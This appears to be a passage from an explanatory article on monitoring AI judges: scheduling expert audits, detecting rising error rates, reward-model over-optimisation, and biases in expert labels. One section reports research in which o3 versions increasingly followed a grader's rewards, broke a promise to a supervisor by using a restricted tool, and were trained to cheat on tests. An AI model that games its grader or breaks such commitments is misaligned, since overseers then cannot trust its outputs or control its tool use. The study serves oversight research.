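A judge's measured error rate describes only the outputs it scored at the time and may no longer hold a month later, so experts have to keep checking. They can label a large batch on a fixed schedule, such as once a quarter, audit a few random outputs every week, or check more when the measured error rises and less when it falls. Engineers have studied this last approach for more than 20 years, because a search guided by a surrogate model keeps producing designs unlike those the model learned from.

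### Surrogates that mislead a search

Jin, Olhofer and Sendhoff (2002) found that a search will settle on the wrong answer if its surrogate has a false optimum. Jin and Sendhoff (2006) describe how easily this happens in *Approximate Fitness Functions*, a patent on the same framework. They trained a small neural network to imitate a standard test function of two variables, using 600 points from an earlier search. The points covered the space unevenly, the network had a false minimum, and the search ended up there. Adding 150 random points solved the problem. On a 12-variable version, they added 450 random points to 1,000 others. The network then fitted its training data well, but the search still went wrong.

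Real tests during the search worked better. Each round produced 12 designs. When Jin and Sendhoff chose designs to test at random, they had to test nine of the 12. Testing the designs the surrogate ranked highest was much more effective. When they also retrained the surrogate on the new results, testing about half the designs was enough to find a good solution.

Many earlier methods ran the real tests at fixed intervals. Jin objects that a surrogate's accuracy can change greatly during a search, and that a fixed interval can make the search swing back and forth when the surrogate is badly wrong. The framework in the patent therefore divides the search into cycles. In some rounds of each cycle every design gets a real test, and in the others the surrogate scores them all. At the end of the cycle, the program measures the surrogate's error, E, on the designs that had real tests and sets

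tested rounds in the next cycle = m_min + ⌊(E / E_max) × (m_max − m_min)⌋,

where E_max is the largest error allowed, m_min and m_max are the fewest and most tested rounds, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. If between one and four rounds can be tested and E is half of E_max, the next cycle has two tested rounds. The minimum is usually one, so that the program always has recent information about the error.

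The rule uses the error on current designs because nobody can reliably measure a surrogate's accuracy everywhere. This works when the search moves in small steps, since the next designs will resemble the last ones, but it would work less well after a sudden change.

Jin and Sendhoff also used the framework to design a turbine blade. With 874 airflow simulations, the search reached a pressure loss of 0.110, compared with 0.113 for a search that used about as many simulations but no surrogate. They estimate that the surrogate saved over 30% of the computing time, because the search had stopped improving after about 120 of its 185 rounds. The patent reports only one run of each search, so the exact saving is uncertain.

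### From rank agreement to untested rounds

Many of these algorithms need only the order of the designs, so later rules measure how well the surrogate ranks them. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs of designs ranked correctly minus the number ranked in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. The share of pairs in the wrong order is therefore (1 − τ)/2.

Loshchilov, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Surrogate-Assisted Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy*, let the surrogate guide the search alone for a number of rounds that falls steadily as its ranking error, e, rises:

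untested rounds = ⌊n_max × (e_max − e) / e_max⌋.

A perfect surrogate gets the maximum number of untested rounds, n_max, and one whose error reaches the threshold e_max gets none. The best number of untested rounds varied widely between problems. On one, it was zero because the surrogate misled the search. On another, one untested round after each tested round made the search 1.7 times as fast, close to the maximum of two. With five to 15 untested rounds after each tested round, the search was two to four times as fast on some problems, far below the theoretical maximum of six to 16, and most of the benefit came from the first few untested rounds.

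*Adaptive Generation-Based Evolution Control for Gaussian Process Surrogate Models* (Repický, Bajer and colleagues, 2017) tested the same approach with a different surrogate and three error measures, one based on τ. Adapting the number of untested rounds worked only slightly better than keeping it constant. Adapting it probably matters most when nobody knows in advance which constant would work.

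A rule from September 2026 uses a few fixed steps. After each tested round, Zim and Holeňa (2026), in *Artificial Neural Networks as Surrogate Models in Black Box Optimization*, compare the real results with the surrogate's predictions and choose the number of surrogate-only rounds from τ:

| Kendall's τ | Pairs in the wrong order | Surrogate-only rounds allowed | Share of rounds with real tests |
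|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 or more | up to 12.5% | 4 | 20% |
| 0.60 to 0.75 | 12.5% to 20% | 3 | 25% |
| 0.45 to 0.60 | 20% to 27.5% | 1 | 50% |
| Below 0.45 | over 27.5% | 0 | 100% |

Zim and Holeňa chose the thresholds to mark weak, moderate and strong agreement and did not derive them from the consequences of a mistake. A single round is also a small sample, with about ten designs for a ten-variable problem under the usual settings. If the true τ is 0.60 and the data are roughly normal, about a third of measurements will be below 0.43 or above 0.77, so chance could change the number of untested rounds from zero to four. Loshchilov and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging the error over recent rounds, but their rule then reacts more slowly when the surrogate actually gets worse.

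### Why a judge's errors change

A laboratory's judge can also become less accurate when it scores something new, such as proofs on a subject that the validation did not cover or answers from a new model. Fiedler found that the same judge can be much less accurate on one model's answers than on another's.

The judge can also change when its maker updates it. A laboratory that knows about an update can have the new version score outputs that experts have already labelled. This requires no new expert checks and shows whether the new version makes more errors on those outputs. It cannot reveal errors on new kinds of output, and it will underestimate the judge's error rate if anyone used those labels to adjust the judge's instructions.

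The judge's pass rate is another free source of information, but it can mislead. If the judge's specificity in the invented pool falls from 90% to 80%, it will pass 21.2% of outputs instead of 11.4%, and the shortlist's precision will fall from 14% to 7.5%. The laboratory would notice the higher pass rate at once, but it would see the same rate if the judge were as accurate as before and the share of good outputs had risen from 2% to 16%. Only expert checks can distinguish the two cases. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 60% instead, the pass rate would barely change, from 11.4% to 11.0%, but the judge would miss 80 good outputs instead of 40.

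### Outputs selected or trained to please the judge

The judge's errors can also become more common when people choose outputs for their high scores, even if the judge and the subject stay the same. In the earlier example with 1,000 candidate designs, the judge's errors were random noise, so a higher score always meant higher expected quality, but this may not hold for real judges.

The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studied reward models, judges whose scores developers use to train other models. Human labels were too expensive for so many experiments, so a large reward model provided the true scores instead. The team trained smaller reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model and measured how the true score changed.

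They used two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model so that it writes answers with higher scores. To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the answers follow the same distribution as before and grows as the two distributions move apart. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed

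best-of-n: R = d(α − βd), and reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. Both curves rise at first, reach a peak and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the peak is at the best of about 1,400 answers, where the true reward is 1.25. Choosing the best of 60,000 would lower it to 1.16. Gao and colleagues had worked out the best-of-n formula from tests of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

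They point out that simple random noise, as in the example with 1,000 designs, could not produce the fall. The reward model must make errors of another kind, which become more common as optimisation continues. Training the reward model on more labels raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Collecting four times as many labels helped, but training on the same labels four times did not.

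The models were from the GPT-3 generation, but later work found similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted its results, with GPT-4's verdicts as a proxy for true quality.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given number of labels can support. In their theoretical model, the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the average gain in true quality is at most

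σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a particular prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the guaranteed ceiling and may do harm. In best-of-n sampling, K is roughly ln n − 1, so the number of answers to choose from should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

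The ceiling rises very slowly with more labels. If every answer is relevant to every prompt, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises it by 38%. If only 1% are relevant, it rises by 80%. Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with up to 300,000 comparisons. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of people and trained smaller models on its judgments. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

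This is a strong argument against collecting one large set of labels and then optimising against the judge indefinitely. The proof assumes that whoever chose the comparisons knew nothing about the answers' quality or which answers would matter later, so it doesn't limit what a laboratory can learn by labelling new outputs as the optimised model produces them. Jin and Sendhoff measured a surrogate's error on current designs for the same reason.

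Training can also teach a model to pay attention to the grader itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. When the grader rewards what users want, a model that does what users want behaves the same as one that does what the grader rewards, so the researchers had to find a way to tell them apart.

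They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies used a given style shows how far the model follows the grader. This difference, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during the run. The corresponding difference changed much less in comparisons that did not involve the grader.

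The researchers found a similar pattern with honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it cannot finish its task without that tool. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time after reading that it rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

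Højmark and colleagues also compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests. The cheating version followed the grader more closely, with a gap of 86 percentage points compared with 33 for the original. Training Kimi K2.5 to cheat had a far smaller effect.

These experiments did not measure a judge's error rate, and the strength of the trend in o3 varied between tests. But if a model learns to produce whatever its grader rewards, we should expect the grader and the experts to disagree on more of its outputs. An error rate measured before training would then understate how often the judge errs on the trained model's outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, recommends auditing saved versions of the model during training as well as after deployment.

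### Noticing a rise in the error rate

All three ways of scheduling checks depend on how many audits it takes to notice a change. Suppose a judge used to give the wrong verdict on 5% of outputs and now does so on 15%. A laboratory wants an 80% chance of noticing, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The usual approximation gives

n = [(1.645 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842 × √(0.15 × 0.85)) / (0.15 − 0.05)]² ≈ 44 random audits.

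The 1.645 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm, and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of noticing. The laboratory could raise an alarm if the judge was wrong on five or more of the 44 outputs. This would catch the rise 81% of the time and give a false alarm 7% of the time, slightly above the 5% target because the number of errors has to be a whole number.

Smaller changes take many more audits to detect. A rise from 5% to 10% takes about 150, and a rise from 5% to 7% takes about 820.

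The right weekly rate depends on how much damage the laboratory can accept before it notices. If the judge scores 10,000 outputs a week, a rise from 5% to 15% adds 1,000 wrong verdicts every week:

| Random audits a week | Weeks until 44 audits | Extra wrong verdicts by then |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 22 | 2 | 2,000 |
| 11 | 4 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 11 | 11,000 |

A laboratory that judged a million outputs a week would also need 44 audits per test, but it would accumulate errors a hundred times as fast, so it should test more often.

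Eleven audits a week add up to 143 a quarter. If experts did them all at the end of the quarter, they would almost certainly notice a rise to 15%, but on average it would have started six and a half weeks earlier. Weekly audits would reach 44 in four weeks. The large batch would also have nearly an 80% chance of revealing a rise to 10%, but weekly audits provide the same 143 labels by the end of the quarter. Weekly audits are therefore usually better than large batches, unless experts are available only at certain times.

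A laboratory can run a small number of random audits all the time and add more when errors become more frequent. It still needs the regular audits, because without them it would not see the rise in errors. After a change it knows about, such as a new version of the judge, it can do 44 audits immediately instead of waiting for the regular ones to reveal a problem.

When good outputs are rare, the overall error rate is a poor measure of how many of them the judge misses. If sensitivity in the invented pool fell from 80% to 40%, the overall error rate would rise only from 10.2% to 11.0%, and experts would need about 9,000 audits to notice the drop. Auditing only the rejects is more efficient, because the share of good outputs among them would triple, from 0.45% to 1.34%. Experts would then need to check about 600 rejects to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop. At 11 rejects a week, that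 would take about a year.

### Why repeated looks mislead

The figure of 44 audits is for a single test for a change in the judge. If the laboratory collected 44 new audits every week and tested each set at the 5% level, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the judge never changed. To keep that chance near 5%, it would need about 120 audits a week and would raise an alarm only when the judge got at least 15 of them wrong.

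Adding each week's audits to the earlier ones does not remove the problem. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true rate at one sample size chosen in advance, but recalculating it as labels arrive creates more chances for a miss. If the data are roughly normal and the interval is calculated at equally spaced sample sizes, the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate is about 14% after five calculations, 19% after ten and 32% after 50. With enough calculations, a miss becomes almost certain. The problem is worse if the laboratory stops auditing as soon as it likes the result, because that result may be one of the misses.

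A confidence sequence solves this by using wider intervals. With at least 95% probability, every interval in the sequence contains the true rate, however many times the laboratory looks and whenever it decides to stop. Statisticians call this property anytime validity.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who bets against a claim about the judge. Suppose the claim is that the judge's error rate is 5%, and the gambler suspects it is 15%. The gambler starts with $1. Each time an audit finds a wrong verdict, the money is multiplied by 0.15/0.05, or 3. Each time the verdict is right, it is multiplied by 0.85/0.95, or about 0.895. If the error rate really is 5%, these bets are fair, because

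0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 0.895 ≈ 1.

A gambler who makes only fair bets and never goes into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever turning $1 into $20. The laboratory can therefore check the total after every audit and reject the claim if the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of ever rejecting a true claim. If the error rate is 15% from the start, rejection takes about 50 audits on average, not much more than the 44 needed for a single test.

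To get a confidence sequence, the laboratory makes similar bets against every possible error rate. It does not know the true rate, so it divides each stake among bets of different sizes. The current interval contains the rates for which the betting balance has not reached $20.

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines such bets with audits aimed at the most informative outputs. Its method, AAELI, uses earlier audits to learn which kinds of output have the most variable human labels. It gives those kinds a higher audit probability and applies the usual inverse-probability weights. It also learns how much weight to give the scores of several cheap judges.

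One test measured how often the judge DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the votes of people who had compared two chatbots' replies. The true rate was about 62%. AAELI needed about 870 human labels on average to produce an interval ten percentage points wide, about 21% fewer than the roughly 1,100 needed by the best rival, a version of Robust ASI adapted for repeated looks at the data. To estimate the average political leaning of news articles with an interval of the same width, AAELI needed 483 labels instead of 566.

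Being able to look at any time still takes more than twice as many labels as looking once. If the laboratory looked only once, a simple random sample of about 360 labels would give an interval of the same width for a rate near 62%, without a judge. A laboratory that reports one figure at the end of each quarter has little reason to buy the extra labels, but there is a much better case for them if it wants to watch the rate every day and stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough.

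The team also used simulated data to test ways of choosing which outputs to audit. At one target width, the learned rule needed 10.4% fewer labels than uniform random audits. Auditing outputs the judges were uncertain about worked about as well as uniform audits, while auditing outputs they disagreed on worked markedly worse. For a laboratory that mainly wants to know whether its judge is still accurate, uniform random audits are nearly as efficient as the learned rule and much easier to run.

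### When the true rate moves

Gao, Hu and colleagues assume that the outputs, the judges' scores and the human labels come from a fixed distribution. Their test on chatbot replies met this assumption by design, because they drew every simulated stream at random from the same 10,000 comparisons. The assumption fails when a judge's accuracy is falling. Anytime validity means a laboratory can check its estimate of a fixed rate repeatedly without invalidating the result, but it does not update the estimate when the rate changes.

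Old audits can hide a change in the error rate. If a laboratory did 600 audits while the error rate was 5% and another 100 after it had risen to 15%, the average over all 700 would be 6.4%. Old audits also delay the gambler. During 100 audits with an error rate of 5%, the $1 would typically shrink to less than a cent. If the rate then rose to 15%, the gambler would need about 70 audits to get back to $1 and about 50 more to reach $20.

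A laboratory should therefore start a new sequence whenever it knows that something has changed, such as the judge's version or the model under evaluation. To catch changes it doesn't know about, it can bring the gambler's money back up to $1 whenever it falls below that. Factories have long used this method, called CUSUM, to notice when a machine starts producing faulty parts. Adding money this way means false alarms will eventually happen, so the laboratory has to choose how far apart they should be. If it raises an alarm at $1,000 instead of $20, false alarms will be at least 1,000 audits apart on average, and it will need about 100 audits to notice a rise from 5% to 15%. At 44 audits a week, the laboratory would notice the rise in a little over two weeks and investigate a false alarm about twice a year at most.

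## How far the expert's verdict can be trusted

All these calculations assume the expert label is correct. If an expert gives the wrong verdict on a random 5% of outputs, a perfect judge will look wrong on those 5%. Random mistakes mainly increase the number of labels a laboratory needs. Mistakes that experts share, or copy from the judge, are worse because extra labels don't remove them.

### Why a perfect judge can look imperfect

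Suppose experts rate outputs on a scale, and each rating is the output's true quality plus a random error. Let B be the variance in true quality between outputs, and W the variance between ratings of the same output. Two experts who work independently have only the true quality in common, so the correlation between their ratings, known as the reliability, is

reliability = B / (B + W).

A judge that knew the true quality exactly could still predict only B out of the total variance B + W. Its R² would therefore equal the reliability. If repeated expert ratings correlate at 0.7, even a perfect judge has an R² of only 0.7. More generally, if the judge's errors are unrelated to the experts' random errors,

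measured R² = reliability × R² with the true quality.

The laboratory should still use the measured R² to plan its budget, because the experts' labels do contain noise. Suppose 100 error-free labels would give the precision it needs. With a reliability of 0.7, the laboratory would need 143 ordinary labels, and a perfect judge with unlimited scores would reduce this to 43. The corrected R² is more useful for deciding what to improve. If the measured R² is 0.63 and the reliability is 0.7, the judge's R² with true quality is already 0.9, so clearer marking criteria for the experts would probably help more than a better judge.

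A perfect judge would agree with an expert more than two experts agree with each other, because it would make no random errors. Agreement between experts is therefore too low a ceiling for a judge's score, though it is often used as one. *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.724 between experts and 0.591 between the judge GPT-5.5 and the majority of human votes, and concludes that the judge reached 82% of the human ceiling. If we treat kappa as a correlation, a perfect judge would score about √0.724, or 0.85, against a single expert, and more against a majority vote. By that standard, GPT-5.5 reached at most about 70% of the ceiling.

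### Random disagreement and shared error

Averaging several ratings of an output reduces random error. The average of k ratings has a reliability of k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r), where r is the reliability of one rating. Averaging ratings from three experts would raise the reliability from 0.7 to about 0.88. But if all experts tend to make the same mistake, averaging won't remove it.

Much human error seems to be of this second kind. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers checked whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and a majority vote of five or six people was right 80.6% of the time. If the errors had been independent, a majority vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time, so the workers evidently tended to misjudge the same sentences.

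Experts can also split into camps that apply different standards. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) simulated people marking objects in images. Agreement improved little beyond six to eight raters, and two opposing camps kept it low even when more raters joined. A laboratory whose experts are split this way needs to decide which standard it wants before it buys more labels.

Errors shared by the experts and the judge are the hardest to notice, because they look like agreement. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) shows how much the measured benefit of AI help can depend on who supplied the labels. In the experiment, 51 high-school students looked for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without help from an AI trained on labels from the public collection that the X-rays came from. Measured against the collection's labels, the help raised their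 accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A separate panel of one radiologist and two trainees considered 23 of the images indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy measured against the panel's labels rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could easily be chance.

The panel may not have been closer to the truth. Before its members met to resolve their differences, they agreed poorly, with a kappa of only 0.38 on whether arthritis was present and 0.18 on the five-grade scale. Even after the meeting, images with identical initial ratings could receive different final grades. The study is small, but it is good evidence that a single set of medical labels can be too uncertain to show whether an AI helps.

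### A second opinion or a new output

A laboratory that wants to estimate average quality can spend its next rating on a new output or on one that an expert has already rated. Suppose m outputs receive k ratings each. The variance of the average and the total cost are

variance = (B + W/k) / m, and cost = m × (cost per output + k × cost per rating),

where the cost per output covers producing it and preparing it for review. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when the product of these two expressions is lowest. Setting the derivative of that product with respect to k to zero gives

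best k = √[(cost per output / cost per rating) × (W / B)].

Suppose each output is a long AI agent run costing $200, each rating costs $50, and experts' ratings correlate at 0.5, so W equals B. The best number of ratings per output is then √4, or two. A budget of $21,000 covers 70 outputs with two ratings each. For the same money, the variance would be 11% higher with 84 outputs rated once each and 4% higher with 60 outputs rated three times each.

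Outputs in an existing pool cost almost nothing extra, so the formula gives a number below one and each output should be rated once. If the outputs in the example were free, rating 210 of them twice would give 50% more variance than rating 420 once. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) proves that, for a fixed number of ratings, rating different items always gives the most precise average. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) also found, in tests on real human ratings, that rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice.

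The formula assumes that the errors in the ratings are independent. If one strict expert rates everything, that strictness biases the whole estimate, and rating more outputs does not reduce the bias. Several experts should therefore share the work. For comparisons between models, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the best number of raters per item rose from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another when the analysis accounted for each rater's habits. Both datasets concern subjective judgments such as toxicity, so a laboratory checking proofs should need far fewer raters.

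Another exception is when good outputs are rare. Suppose experts in the invented pool recognise every good output but wrongly pass 1% of the bad ones. A random sample of 500 would contain about ten good outputs and five false passes, so the estimated base rate would be 3% instead of 2%, and a larger sample would have the same bias. Having a second expert recheck only the 15 passes would remove nearly all of this bias and require 3% more labels. The second expert should also get some outputs that the first rejected, without being told which ones the first passed.

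The judge's probabilities can suggest where else a second opinion would be useful. Wang and Li compared language models' probabilities with five human labels on each of 3,575 news sentences. When a model labeled a sentence as factual or as opinion, more people generally agreed if the model's probability was high. This pattern did not hold for sentences the models labeled as mixed, so the probabilities are only a rough guide.

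### Reviewers who see the machine's verdict first

Experts check outputs that an AI judge has already scored, so they can easily be shown the judge's verdict. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) measured how seeing an AI's answer changes people's judgments. In their first experiment, 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases and judged how likely each defendant was to be guilty. A supposed AI gave the wrong answer in the last case. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI's answer, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged it afterwards.

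The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing a wrong answer first moved people's judgments about ten points towards it, or roughly half a standard deviation. Judging first did not protect people once they had seen the wrong answers and could confirm or change them. Of those who had judged first, 31.3% got all three of these cases right, compared with 29.5% of the others. Few people accepted a wrong answer outright (25 of 150 in the first experiment), but many moved away from the right one. A laboratory should therefore save the expert's first verdict and use it to measure the judge.

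These participants were not legal experts, but experience only partly protects against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

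Anchored labels also make the judge look better than it is. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to assign themes to quotes from community conversations. Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, the majority of annotators chose 40% of the themes it suggested. When they could see the suggestions, they chose 81% to 87%. GPT-4's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. Annotators who saw suggestions did not work faster, although they also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

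The same thing would distort an estimate for the invented pool. If experts accepted the judge's verdict on 30% of the outputs it got wrong, the base rate estimated from their labels would be 4.8% instead of 2%. The judge's measured R² would rise from about 0.10 to 0.34, so the laboratory would also buy too few labels. Correcting the judge with a random sample would not help, because the expert labels used for the correction would contain some of the judge's errors.

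Some errors are much harder for reviewers to catch than others. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. They caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the reporting rules. People who had to enter the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections. Sceptics of AI were more accurate. A bonus for the best performers made no clear difference. Everyone saw the AI's figures, so the experiment does not show how people would have done without them.

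### The case for showing the judge's reasons

Hiding the judge's work also has drawbacks. The essay *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* argues that grading long answers without help is slow and inconsistent. It suggests that experts list the information a good answer needs and let an AI look for it. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), labels filled in by an AI cut the average time to annotate a video from 190 to 146 seconds.

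Reasons may also help experts reach better answers. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with different kinds of help from GPT-4. Those who saw its step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Part of this gain may have come from GPT-4's diagnoses being better, because it was right on 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. In cases where all versions of the help were equally right or wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect, although this comparison leaves out the cases where the help differed most.

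In the randomised trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists usually noticed when the AI had invented something, and those who worked with it made fewer errors overall. This is a strong reason to let doctors use such systems when treating patients, but a weaker reason to show the judge's verdict to experts whose labels will be used to evaluate the judge, because those labels need to be independent as well as accurate.

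Showing reviewers evidence without the AI's verdict may be a good compromise. Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of AI help on sentences their AI was unsure about. Search results and quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's verdict was right, and did not lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's verdict and reasoning made people significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong. In a later round, when the workers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence made them less accurate overall. Help that suits new reviewers may therefore not suit specialists.

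A laboratory can get some of both benefits by recording the expert's blind verdict first, then showing the expert the judge's reasons and recording any change separately. If the expert and the judge still disagree, a second expert can decide without knowing which verdict came from the judge. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), two people labelled answers blind and agreed on about 85% of them, and a language model settled the rest. This is risky because the model decides the hardest cases and may share the judge's errors.

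The other expert should also recheck a random sample of the outputs on which the first expert and the judge agreed. Rechecking only disagreements can make the judge look better but never worse, because it cannot reveal mistakes that the first expert and the judge both made.

### Cheaper reviewers before specialists

The price of a human check varies more than a hundredfold. Beck and colleagues paid online workers £1.95 to check ten tables, or about 20 pence per table, while Unell and colleagues cite an oncologist's rate that comes to about $42 for five minutes. Many laboratories therefore have cheaper reviewers filter outputs before specialists check them, as the Erdős team did.

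Suppose generalists in the invented pool pass 90% of good outputs and reject 80% of bad ones, while specialists pass 95% and reject 98%. If each stage's errors are independent, the shares multiply:

| Stage | Good outputs left | Bad outputs left |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 200 | 9,800 |
| After the judge | 160 | 980 |
| After the generalists | 144 | 196 |
| After the specialists | 137 | 4 |

Final recall is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.95, or 68%, although no single stage misses more than a fifth of the good outputs that reach it. Sending the whole shortlist to specialists at $42 a check would cost about $48,000 and find 152 good outputs. With generalists at $5 a check, the total cost falls to about $20,000 and the number of good outputs found falls to 137. The laboratory saves about $1,800 for each good output it loses, which is worthwhile for most searches but perhaps not for finding dangerous software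 flaws.

Real errors are rarely independent. Generalists are more likely to miss bad outputs that the judge also missed, so specialists will probably receive more than 196 of them. Good outputs that the judge passed may also be easier to recognise, in which case recall will be higher than 68%. But generalists may reject many outputs that specialists would pass, as happened in the legal test on opioid documents.

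AI may help the cheaper reviewers most. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that AI suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. However, biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit, and adding the AI's reasoning did not restore it. Less experienced radiologists were also the most easily misled in the mammogram experiment, so specialists should check a random sample of what the generalists reject. In the example, the generalists reject 800 outputs, of which 16 are good. Specialists would find about one good output per 50 checks of these rejects, compared with about one per 220 checks of the judge's rejects.
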